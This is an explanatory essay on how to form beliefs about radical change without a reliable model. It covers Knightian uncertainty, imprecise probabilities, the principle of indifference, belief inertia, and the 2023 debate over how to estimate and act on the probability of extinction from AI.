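# Predicting radical change without a reliable model

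## The question and the terms it needs

Predicting radical change means forming a belief about whether a long-running pattern, in human affairs or in nature, will be replaced by a different one. People usually predict with models fitted to past data, and they trust those models because they worked under past conditions. A radical change departs from those conditions, so the usual reason for trusting the models no longer holds, just when the stakes are high. The problem belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Economists, policy analysts and professional forecasters have also worked on it, and it came up again in 2023 in a public dispute over artificial intelligence.

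A small case has the same structure as the large ones. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) described a manufacturer considering a large commitment to expand his factory. Suppose he has ten years of sales ledgers from a period with no rival product, and a competitor has just announced one. The ledgers contain plenty of information about how his sales respond to price, season and the state of trade, but none about how they respond to a rival. He will still make an estimate, as Knight observed of business decisions generally, and act on it.

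What he may believe depends on three questions. Can he coherently hold that he cannot say anything at all, and mean something other than that he is very unsure? Does the lack of a good model justify expecting sales to continue as before? How well have professional forecasters predicted radical change in the past? The same questions arise when predicting a war, the collapse of a state or a new technology.

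Keeping them apart requires three terms. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If the manufacturer thinks the expansion slightly more likely to pay than not, his credence that it will pay is perhaps 0.55. A *model* is any rule, in equations or in words, that turns what someone knows about a process into an expectation about its results, such as "sales rise by 5 per cent a year". *Out-of-sample* describes cases or conditions that the builder of a model did not use in building it. Next year's sales are mildly out-of-sample even if the rival never appears, but much more so if it does, because the conditions themselves are then new. A model that predicts sales well without the rival will also predict them well with the rival only if the old relationships still hold, and the manufacturer does not know whether they will.

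He could also set the ledgers aside and count how often past expansions paid. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to, such as the last hundred factory expansions in his trade. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 60 of the hundred expansions paid, the base rate is 0.6. He might reasonably prefer a narrower class, such as expansions begun just as a rival arrived, but that class may contain only four cases.

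Finally, a *break* is a lasting change in the process that produces events, rather than an unusual result of an unchanged process. If a rival permanently takes half of a business's customers, that is a break, but a winter in which nobody buys is not one if the customers return in spring. The ledger may look the same in both cases for the first few months.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

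Knight wanted to explain why businesses go on making profits when, in the economic theory of his day, competition tends to eliminate them. He traced the puzzle to the everyday use of "risk" for two different situations. He kept that word for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances, and used *uncertainty* for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

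People can come to know a distribution by calculation or by counting. We can calculate that a perfect die lands on six one time in six without throwing it. A champagne producer has to learn from experience that a nearly constant share of his bottles will burst, and he then treats the loss as a cost, like labour. An insurer cannot tell which building will burn, but across enough buildings the total loss is predictable, so the insurer can charge for it. Risk of this kind does not upset anyone's plans and so, on Knight's theory, cannot explain profit. The manufacturer's decision is different because there are too few similar cases for a table of past results to be of much use.

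Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than its later fame suggests. He conceded that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough similarity. He saw every gradation between a uniform group of fire hazards and a one-off judgement. Whether the manufacturer faces risk or uncertainty therefore depends partly on his choice of reference class, that is, on how closely other people's expansions must resemble his own to be included.

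Knight also insisted that people do put odds on unique cases. The manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out, then estimates how far to trust that judgment. Knight even wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. But he denied that the resulting fraction measures an objective probability. This claim is narrower than the one many readers take from him, because it leaves open whether someone facing uncertainty has a credence, or ought to have one.

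In the same chapter he listed the ways people differ when they face uncertainty. For completeness, he added events so revolutionary, and so unexpected by anyone, that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement, although these are not a difference between people. He did not develop the thought, but it is the nearest he came to discussing radical change in the sense that matters here.

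Sixteen years later, John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article that answered critics of his book on the same subject. His examples are still cited. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately uncertain. He then listed matters about which "we simply do not know" because there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability: the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970.

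The items on Keynes's list differ in how much of a record they had. In 1937 there were long records of copper prices and European wars, so somebody could have worked out a base rate for either, but there was no record for the society of 1970. Keynes did not explain why a count of past wars would fall short of a scientific basis, though the obvious reply on his behalf is that the Europe of 1937 did not resemble any earlier Europe closely enough. The outbreak of war in September 1939 is not evidence for or against his claim, because he had said there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability, not that war was unlikely.

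People have to act even without a reliable model, and Keynes described three habits they rely on. They treat the present as a much better guide to the future than an honest look at the past would justify, they accept current prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and they copy the majority. The first habit resembles what one might call the *continuity default*, the rule that without a good model one should expect things to go on as before. But Keynes was describing what investors do, and he did not think the evidence supported them. In a passage from his 1936 book, reproduced in *Keynes's General Theory, chapter 12* (2009) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he called the assumption a convention and added that we know from experience that the existing state of affairs is very unlikely to continue indefinitely. He also rejected the argument that the assumption is justified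 because, to an ignorant person, errors in either direction are equally probable. He thought beliefs with such a weak foundation were liable to change suddenly and violently.

The term now common in policy analysis is *deep uncertainty*. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, took the phrase from a talk that the economist Kenneth Arrow gave about climate policy, and supplied a definition of their own. On their account a decision is deeply uncertain if the analysts cannot tell, or the people who must decide cannot settle among themselves, at least one of three things:

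- which models describe how the parts of the system interact;
- which probabilities to attach to the main variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The manufacturer could run into all three. He does not know how customers behave when they have a choice, he has no figure for the chance that the rival will sell at a loss, and his partner may care more about keeping the workforce than about the return on capital.

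Deep uncertainty is broader than what Knight or Keynes had in mind, because disagreement alone is enough. Suppose the manufacturer has a credence of 0.9 that the expansion will pay and his partner has one of 0.1. Neither is especially unsure, yet together they face deep uncertainty. So a question can be deeply uncertain even when some individuals have grounds for an opinion on it.

Later work draws finer distinctions. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* distinguishes a condition in which people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood from a deeper one in which they know only that they do not know. The two call for different treatment, because a planner can test a plan against a list of futures, even an unranked one. The term "deep uncertainty" was still in use in 2019, when Marchau, Walker and colleagues edited *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*,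 a volume on the methods developed for such conditions.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose we ask three people whether a trend that has lasted for generations, such as the growth of world output per head, will break by 2050. One answers "50 per cent", another answers "somewhere between 5 and 80 per cent", and the third declines to answer. These are different responses, though in conversation all three might pass for "I have no idea".

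Someone who answers "50 per cent" is saying that a break is exactly as likely as no break. Someone who gives the range rules out credences of 0.01 and 0.9 but does not pick a point within the range. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise credence. Its midpoint is 42.5 per cent, so it is not just a modest way of saying 50. Someone who declines to answer rules out nothing. It is a further question whether declining amounts to giving a range from 0 to 1 or does not belong on the scale at all.

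Serious thinkers have defended each of these answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, a survey of theories of imprecise belief, reports that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey was willing to spread his belief evenly over the possibilities and to regard the result as a precise description of his uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, an even spread gives 50 per cent. The statistician I. J. Good held that most personal probabilities can be narrowed only to an interval. Isaac Levi, another philosopher, comes closest to the person who declines to answer. He argued that it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement, and that someone thinking clearly may refuse because the evidence would make any number arbitrary. Keynes had gone some way in this direction in his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, where he maintained that some pairs of probabilities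 cannot be compared, so that neither is greater and they are not equal.

An example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, also recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what a single probability leaves out. Someone has to judge three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are about equally good. She has never heard of either player in the second. She has heard that one player in the third is far better, but not which. Asked for the chance that the player who serves first will win, she might well answer 50 per cent each time, though her information differs in each case. For the first match, she has reliable grounds for a figure near 50 and for no other. For the second, she has no reason to favour any figure. For the third, the best-supported figures are those near 0 and near 100, and her answer of 50 is among the worst supported.

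### What "as before" can mean

"Things will go on as before" can mean several different forecasts. If the manufacturer had 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 customers in four successive years, it would have 8,000 in the fifth year if the number of customers stayed the same, 12,000 if the yearly increase stayed the same, and 16,000 if the growth rate stayed the same.

If the level persists, the answer is 8 thousand. Forecasters call this a *no-change forecast*, meaning that the next value equals the latest one. If growth persists at its latest pace, 4 thousand new customers a year, the answer is 12 thousand. If the law behind the figures persists, and that law is that the number doubles every year, the answer is 16 thousand. All three forecasts can be described as assuming that nothing changes, but five years after the last entry they give 8, 28 and 256 thousand.

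The third meaning has its own difficulty, because more than one law can produce the same four figures. Zero, one, two and three straight cuts divide a cake into at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 pieces, but four cuts yield at most 15, not the 16 that doubling would give. A trend can also end without any change in the law behind it. Suppose that each customer wins over one new household a year until none are left, and that the town has 10 thousand households. The series, in thousands, then runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10. Anyone watching the growth rate would report that a long boom had collapsed in the fifth year. But the same process produced all the figures, so by the definition above there has been no break.

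Knight recognized this when he separated change from uncertainty. If all changes followed invariable laws that everyone knew, people could foresee them indefinitely far ahead, however large they were. A manufacturer who knew the size of the town could easily plan for the fifth year, but one who had only the four figures and chose to expect more of the same would still have to decide whether to build for 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 customers.

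## Does "nobody can predict this" support any conclusion?

The 2023 dispute began in March, when the economist Tyler Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He was answering people who thought that artificial intelligence might well destroy humanity. He claimed, without looking for a mistake in their arguments, that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology like this one, and that arguing over the details gives people the illusion that they can.

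He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes it would bring. He argued that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not its medium- or long-term effects. He concluded that we should adopt "radical agnosticism" and treat every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. On this view, extinction by AI is a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine.

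He also explained why intelligent people end up so worried. Destroying is easier than creating, and it is also easier to describe, since saying that everything ends takes one sentence and explaining how a transformed society would work takes many. Someone who reasons about the future from scratch will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they continue.

None of this yet shows what anyone should do. Cowen himself raised the comparison with a passenger who has no idea whether a plane can land safely, and who would usually refuse to board. He answered that people can't opt out of radical change in the same way. Most living Americans have known only a world of American dominance and no radical technological change. He expected the second condition to end and thought the first was under strain. Since "ongoing stasis" was not an option, he saw a choice between an upheaval that brings the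 benefits of AI and one that might bring no benefits. He saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down, and he did not want China to take the lead. So he recommended going ahead, while supporting (and in part funding) research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

Cowen expected upheaval, probably soon, so anyone who accuses him of inferring from ignorance that life will go on as before has misread him. He also thought that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. He used printing and fire both as evidence that nobody foresees such changes and as examples of technologies that people were right to adopt. If those examples are a guide to whether AI will do more good than harm, then the long-run balance of its effects, which is the point in dispute, is predictable after all.

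### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. His title refers to the inference from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, so he too thought survival more likely than not, but he objected to the inference. He could not tell how Cowen got from uncertainty to reassurance, so he offered three reconstructions and applied two of them to an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

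Perhaps Cowen was relying on a base rate. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence, and under radical uncertainty nobody has any. But no starship has ever approached Earth, so there is no base rate for what happens when one does. For AI, people can construct more than one base rate. A hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander countered with about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species arose from an earlier relative of ours and, by his account, wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100 per cent. Anyone using one of these rates would have to argue that its cases are the better comparison for AI. This reconstruction only partly fits Cowen's post. He gave no count of harmless inventions, but he did treat AI as a successor to printing and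 fire, and he did not defend that comparison.

The second reconstruction is much closer to his words. If death is one of a hundred possible outcomes, its chance appears to be 1 per cent. Alexander's list of outcomes for the starship includes aliens who are scientists, missionaries or long dead, and aliens who want to buy uranium and leave. Thinking of another hundred outcomes would halve the estimated chance of death without any new information about the ship. The method works only if the listed outcomes are equally likely, and these differ widely in how specific they are. "The aliens want to study us" includes far more possibilities than a religion that obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years.

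The argument would still fail if every scenario were equally likely. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely scenarios, and everyone dies in thirty of them, each time by a different route. Each scenario has a 1 per cent chance, as Cowen says, but the chance of extinction is 30 per cent. Cowen himself relies on this kind of addition, because he thinks any particular upheaval is unlikely but is confident that some upheaval will come. To call extinction distant, he needs a reason to think that few of the possible futures end that way, and agnosticism about the future doesn't provide one.

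Alexander's last suggestion was a rule that anything nobody can prove has a probability of zero. His example was the worry in early 2020 that the new coronavirus might spread from person to person. By his account, doctors found that nobody had studied the question, announced that there was "no evidence" of such spread, and then assumed it wasn't happening without requiring evidence for that. Alexander names no doctors, so the story illustrates the mistake but is weak evidence that anyone made it. The rule also fits Cowen badly, because he called extinction possible and funded work to prevent it.

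Alexander then asked what number "distant possibility" stands for. It might mean 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent, and someone who accepts one of these figures may have no reason to accept another. He proposed that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that anyone who gives a different figure must make a specific case for it. The 50 per cent rule is open to objection, because an ignorant person can divide up the possibilities in more than one way, and each division can give a different probability, but the demand for a specific case does not depend on that rule.

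Cowen has since made a bold forecast in his own field, economics. In March 2026 he announced a monograph on the rise and decline of marginalism, the approach that explains choices by the effects of small changes. According to the blog post *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), its last chapter is titled "Why Marginalism Will Dwindle, and What Will Replace It?". That is a prediction about where a body of knowledge is heading, and according to a well-known argument, nobody can make such predictions by rational means. The forecast does not, however, retract anything Cowen wrote about extinction.

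### What Popper's argument rules out

The argument is due to the philosopher Karl Popper, whom Cowen invoked when he urged readers to let their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" pull them away from worry. Popper attacked what he called historicism, the search for laws of history from which people could predict its course, with Marx as a leading example. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed a refutation on strictly logical grounds. Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets it out in five steps:

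1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper thought the second step was convincing on its own. If knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow. Anyone who could have explained in 1850 how to build a television would already have invented it. He admitted that this argument was not a proof, but said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

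He also immediately narrowed this conclusion. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument refutes historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the events being predicted. An economist can still say what a tax cut will probably do next year if other things stay the same.

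The argument may rule out predicting that a break will come, or only what it will contain, depending on how much a forecaster has to know about a discovery in advance. A critic in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. Some of them may have been lucky. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, distinguishes a prediction, which rests on evidence, from a lucky guess, which only happens to come true. But Popper's logic does not show that all of them had to be guessing.

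The same critic objects more directly that Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so of course nobody has any of it now. A professor might as well tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question he does not know the answer to. That reason is true of any such question, but it does not show that the exam contains one. The critic is happy to bet that people will go on making discoveries nobody anticipated, since they always have. The bet is sensible, but it is an inference from experience rather than a theorem, and it assumes that this pattern in history will continue.

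People have predicted radical change without saying what it would involve. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams derived a law of accelerating progress from the rate at which coal output doubled, then extended it to thought. In 1909 he wrote that by 2025 or sooner the curve would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a technological singularity, a transformation so deep that human affairs could not continue as we know them. He held that people could be more certain that it would happen than how.

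Popper's argument does not apply to either forecast, because neither man claimed to know a future discovery. That does not make the forecasts good. The year 2025 passed without the rate of progress becoming infinite, and coal output was always weak evidence for a law about thought. Fisher and Severini find that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend largely on assumptions like these about how far ahead people can predict and what path technology follows over the long run, and less on technical knowledge of the systems.

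Popper's argument also counts against predictions of continuity. "Things will go on as before" is a claim about the course of history, and a discovery could falsify it as easily as any other. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would cause mass starvation, and could not know what people would later learn about producing food. Although Malthus predicted a catastrophe, he assumed that knowledge of farming would stay much the same.

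### When may a government act on a probability?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower argument than Popper's. They largely agree with Alexander that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they do not mind if researchers or companies do so, but they object to governments basing policy on the results. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a probability stated without evidence gives nobody a reason to accept it. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years, for example, the public would ask for the evidence.

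Narayanan and Kapoor recognise only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is induction, which means counting past cases, as an insurer does with drivers. It works to the degree that the process behind the old cases resembles the process behind the new one. It works very well for coins. Estimates of accident risk might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. A Greek exit from the euro would have been harder to match with past cases, since it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction by AI is harder still. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

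A forecaster can also proceed deductively, from a model that both sides trust. The paper's example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. The paper's one exception outside fiction is asteroid impacts, where scientists combine both methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Such extreme out-of-sample prediction is credible because the system is purely physical. Forecasters have no comparable data or models for technological progress and the way governments respond to it.

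Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard the remaining option, subjective judgement, as an independent basis for prediction, because a judgement still has to draw on past cases or a theory, even if the forecaster cannot say which. In a 2022 tournament they cite, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among skilled forecasters. Past success does not settle whom to believe, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and no realistic number of scored forecasts would expose someone who exaggerates very rare risks.

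Both essays tell a story about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a landing that nobody has any sign of, while in Alexander's story astronomers have already seen the ship. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether existing systems are like that ship, already visible evidence of radical change to come, and no general principle about uncertainty can settle that.

Forecasters reply that someone who refuses to give a number is still making a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Giving numbers also makes clear what would change people's minds. Suppose Ann puts the risk of some catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and Ben puts it at 10 per cent. Ann thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious warning incident within five years, and would raise her estimate to 5 per cent if it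 happened. Ben thinks the incident is 80 per cent likely and would raise his only to 11 per cent. After five years, one of them will have been surprised, even though the catastrophe has neither happened nor become impossible. This is a good argument for stating beliefs as numbers, but it does not show that Ben's 10 per cent was well founded, so the complaint about governments largely stands.

Their own position is weaker where they conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. "Likely to increase" is itself a probability judgement about an unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. They also examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the field's attraction to people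 who already think AI powerful, but set aside the reasons for underestimating it. They justify this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a sound rule for a free society, but deciding who has to make the case to the public doesn't help estimate how large the danger is.

### Saying "I don't know"

Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay went further in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). According to the science writer Tom Chivers (2020), who reviewed it with some alarm, they want forecasters to say "likely" or "I don't know" instead of "75 per cent". They think "I don't know" is the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years.

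One of Kay and King's main examples is Barack Obama's decision about a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 30 to 95 per cent that bin Laden was there. Obama called it "50/50", which Kay and King take to mean that he did not know, not that the probability was one half. In another example, from the financial crisis, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Chivers notes that even a day of 7 standard deviations should occur only about once in three billion years. Several days of even larger moves in a row therefore show that the model was wrong.

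Chivers agrees about the model but not about the remedy, because he thinks forecasters can leave room for surprises and still use numbers. He cites forecasts for Bolivia's 2020 presidential election that gave four named candidates 27, 31, 16 and 23 per cent and kept 3 per cent for someone else or another outcome. He counts about two global financial crises in the past century, so he would start from a 20 per cent chance of one in a given decade and adjust from there. He also argues that someone who refuses all numbers cannot say that a leading candidate has a better chance of winning than a robot dinosaur.

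The two sides disagree more in their advice than in their reasons. A long run of elections will show if 3 per cent is too little to allow for surprises, but there is no long run of unprecedented events to show how much to allow for them. Two crises in a century are also a very small sample. On the other hand, the dinosaur example shows only that people can rank some possibilities, which they can do without an exact figure for each. Saying "likely" also differs from saying "I don't know", because it commits the speaker to a claim.

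### No support for X and support for not-X

Cowen's account of why people talk themselves into pessimism is a reason to trust their arguments less. Suppose someone put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, then raised it to 30 after reading a great deal. If she now decides that the reading persuaded her only because disasters are easy to describe, she should return to about 5 per cent. She has no new reason to go lower, though she still has to ask what her original estimate was based on.

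The manufacturer with the new rival is in the same position if his partner shows him a survey that predicts a collapse in sales, and he then finds that the survey is worthless. He no longer has that reason to expect a collapse, but the survey's worthlessness gives him no reason to expect last year's sales again. Even without a collapse, sales could decline slowly, boom or shift to different products, as well as stay the same.

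Finding no evidence for a claim can count against it, but only if someone has looked where evidence would probably have turned up. Suppose a doctor in early 2020 has a credence of 0.3 that the new virus spreads between people. A study of patients' close contacts would find signs of spread 80 per cent of the time if the virus does spread between people, and 10 per cent of the time, by error, if it does not. If the study finds no signs of spread, her credence should fall to 0.06 divided by 0.69, or about 0.09. If nobody has done the study, her credence should stay at 0.3.

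## What total ignorance looks like in the mathematics of belief

The doctor with no study to go on still has a credence of 0.3. Someone who insists that nobody can say anything about a future break claims to have no such figure, and to differ from a person who is merely very unsure. If the difference is real, that person should be able to describe their position as a state of belief. The description would have to determine which bets they should accept, which claims they should find more likely than others, and how they should respond to evidence. The obvious candidate is a probability of one half.

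### Equal shares

Under the *principle of indifference*, people should give several possibilities equal probabilities unless they have a positive reason not to. According to Martin's review of statistical methods, *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), Keynes chose this name in 1921 for what earlier writers had called the principle of insufficient reason. Alexander's 50 per cent rule applies the principle to a true-or-false statement when someone has no reason to favour either answer.

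In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the philosopher Vallinder tests the principle on three urns, each holding a hundred marbles. The first holds fifty black marbles and fifty white. The second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. The third holds marbles of unknown colours. For each urn, Vallinder asks what credence someone should have that a marble drawn at random will be black.

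The answer is 1/2 for the half-and-half urn, because she knows the chances, and the principle also gives 1/2 for the urn with the unknown ratio. For the urn of unknown colours, the answer depends on how she divides the possibilities. If she divides them into "black" and "not black", she gets 1/2. If she uses the eleven basic colour words of English, she gets 1/11, about 9 per cent. Nothing she knows about the urn favours one division over the other.

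Alexander's rule always chooses the two-way division, so it is definite, but it fails when the ignorant person considers more than one statement. She is totally uncertain whether the marble is black, white or red, so each of the three statements gets 50 per cent. They add up to 150 per cent, although the marble can be only one colour. She could apply the rule to black alone, but she has no reason to single out black. Likewise, she might give 50 per cent to "growth will break by 2050", or a third each to a lasting speed-up, a lasting slowdown and no break, which makes a break twice as likely as continuity. So total uncertainty cannot mean 50 per cent. Anyone who gives that figure has to make a specific case for it, as Alexander demanded of people who give any other figure.

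The trouble also arises with measured quantities. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If someone knows nothing else, it seems reasonable to put the chance of a side of 1 metre or less at 1/2. But the boxes have faces of up to 4 square metres, and an even spread over areas puts the chance of a face of 1 square metre or less at 1/4, even though the boxes with those faces are exactly the ones with sides of 1 metre or less.

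Forecasters can run into this problem with growth. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an economy will double in size every 10 to 40 years. An even spread over those doubling times gives a 20 per cent chance that it doubles faster than every 16 years. But the same range can be stated as 2.5 to 10 doublings a century. An even spread over those rates gives a 50 per cent chance, because doubling every 16 years means 6.25 doublings a century, the midpoint of the range. Some defenders of the principle of indifference, such as Jon Williamson, would tell her to use whichever description her evidence came in. That yields an answer, but two people could then disagree about the economy because one read a table of doubling times and the other a table of growth rates.

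The philosopher John Norton, whom Bradley cites for similar arguments, holds that neutral support is not a probability. A short calculation shows why someone might think so. Suppose that complete neutrality means giving the same value to every claim that could be either true or false. "Black", "white" and "black or white" then all get that value. Black and white exclude each other, so the probability of "black or white" is the sum of their probabilities. The value must therefore equal twice itself, which makes it zero. But "not black" gets the same value too, and the probabilities of "black" and "not black" must add up to 1, so the value would also have to be one half, which is a contradiction.

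A single probability of one half, which left out so much about the three tennis matches, also fails to distinguish indifference from indecision. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, compare a coin that someone knows to be perfectly symmetrical with one that, for all she knows, is heavily loaded or has two heads. In both cases her beliefs should stay the same if "heads" and "tails" are swapped, and the only single probability that meets this condition is one half. If she is offered a choice between a one-euro bet on heads and a one-euro bet on tails, both at even odds, she is indifferent with the symmetrical coin because she has judged the bets equally good, but undecided with the other coin because she has no basis for a judgement.

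The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that a small bonus can distinguish indifference from indecision. Someone who knows a coin is symmetrical should prefer to bet on heads if heads pays an extra cent, but someone who is undecided between the two bets may still be undecided after the cent is added.

### Ranges instead of numbers

An imprecise credence replaces the single probability function with a set of them. Each function in the set assigns a number to every claim under consideration and obeys the ordinary rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The person whose beliefs the committee represents holds only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences in a break by 2050 run from 0.05 to 0.8, her credence is that whole range. She considers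 a break more likely than drawing the one marked ticket from a hundred, because every member does, but she has no view on whether it is more likely than heads on a fair coin. When she learns something, each member updates their credence in the usual way, and the updated credences make up her new range.

A well-known problem by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that people sometimes reason with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they gave each colour a single probability, the first preference would mean that they thought red more likely than blue. The second would mean that they thought blue or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and so blue more likely than red. No set of exact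 probabilities fits both preferences. A range does, with red at 1/3 and blue anywhere from 0 to 2/3, provided that the bettor prefers known odds to unknown ones. These choices are weak evidence that people have ranges, though. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than its fame suggests, and people who show it may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet knows something about the urn.

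Total ignorance means giving the widest possible range of probabilities, from 0 to 1. Martin defines it as answering "between 0 and 1" to every question about an unknown quantity, except those whose answer is certain in advance. De Cooman and Miranda describe the same state in terms of bets, saying that a completely ignorant person should accept only bets on which she cannot lose anything. So neither 50 per cent nor a range from 5 to 80 per cent expresses "I cannot say anything".

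The totally ignorant person still has a few opinions, because some follow from logic without any evidence. A break by 2040 is also a break by 2050, so every member of her committee considers a break by 2050 at least as probable as one by 2040, and she must too.

Someone with a range from 0 to 1 on one question can still have definite beliefs about others. Suppose her credence that a coin will land heads ranges from 0 to 1, but she is sure that the order of the tosses makes no difference. Bradley shows that her credence in getting one head and one tail in the next two tosses can then be at most 1/2. Someone who knew nothing would have a range from 0 to 1 for that as well.

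Learning something can make a range of probabilities wider. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes two patients, Oreta and Tang, in a clinical trial. A fair draw decides which of them gets treatment I and which gets treatment II, and nobody knows which treatment is better. Before the draw, the chance that Oreta will improve more than Tang is exactly 1/2. After we learn that Tang has treatment I, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The 1/2 depended on the draw being fair, and once we know the result, only our ignorance about the treatments remains.

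### Ten heads in a row

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads ten times in ten. How confident should someone be of heads on the next toss?

It is easiest to begin with a person who has a single probability function. Bradley describes a family of such functions with two numbers. One is her credence in heads before any tosses, *c*. The other, *w*, measures how slowly she changes her mind, and we can read it as the number of tosses that her starting opinion is worth. After *n* tosses with *k* heads, her credence in heads on the next toss is

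(*wc* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

If she starts by spreading her belief evenly over every possible bias, *c* is 0.5 and *w* is 2, so ten heads raise her credence to 11/12, about 92 per cent. This is a case of the rule of succession, an old formula for reasoning from unbroken records. If her starting opinion is worth 1,000 tosses instead, the same ten heads raise it only to 510/1,010, barely above 50 per cent.

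A committee of everyone in this family would include every starting credence between 0 and 1, combined with every possible degree of stubbornness. Statisticians call the corresponding distributions over the coin's bias *Beta priors*. Before the first toss, the committee's credences in heads range from 0 to 1. After ten heads, every member is more confident of heads, but the range is still 0 to 1, because each figure in it is still some member's credence. For example, a member who started at 4.05 per cent, with an opinion worth 1,000 tosses, is now at 50.5/1,010, which is exactly 5 per cent. Even a million heads would not narrow the range, because the committee also has members whose opinions are worth billions of tosses.

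This is *belief inertia*, the inability of a sufficiently imprecise credence to change, whatever evidence arrives. Vallinder illustrates it with a thousand tosses that come out 500 heads and 500 tails. The range does not shrink at all, though most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair. Any single member of the range would eventually get close to the coin's true bias, but no number of tosses is enough to bring all of them close.

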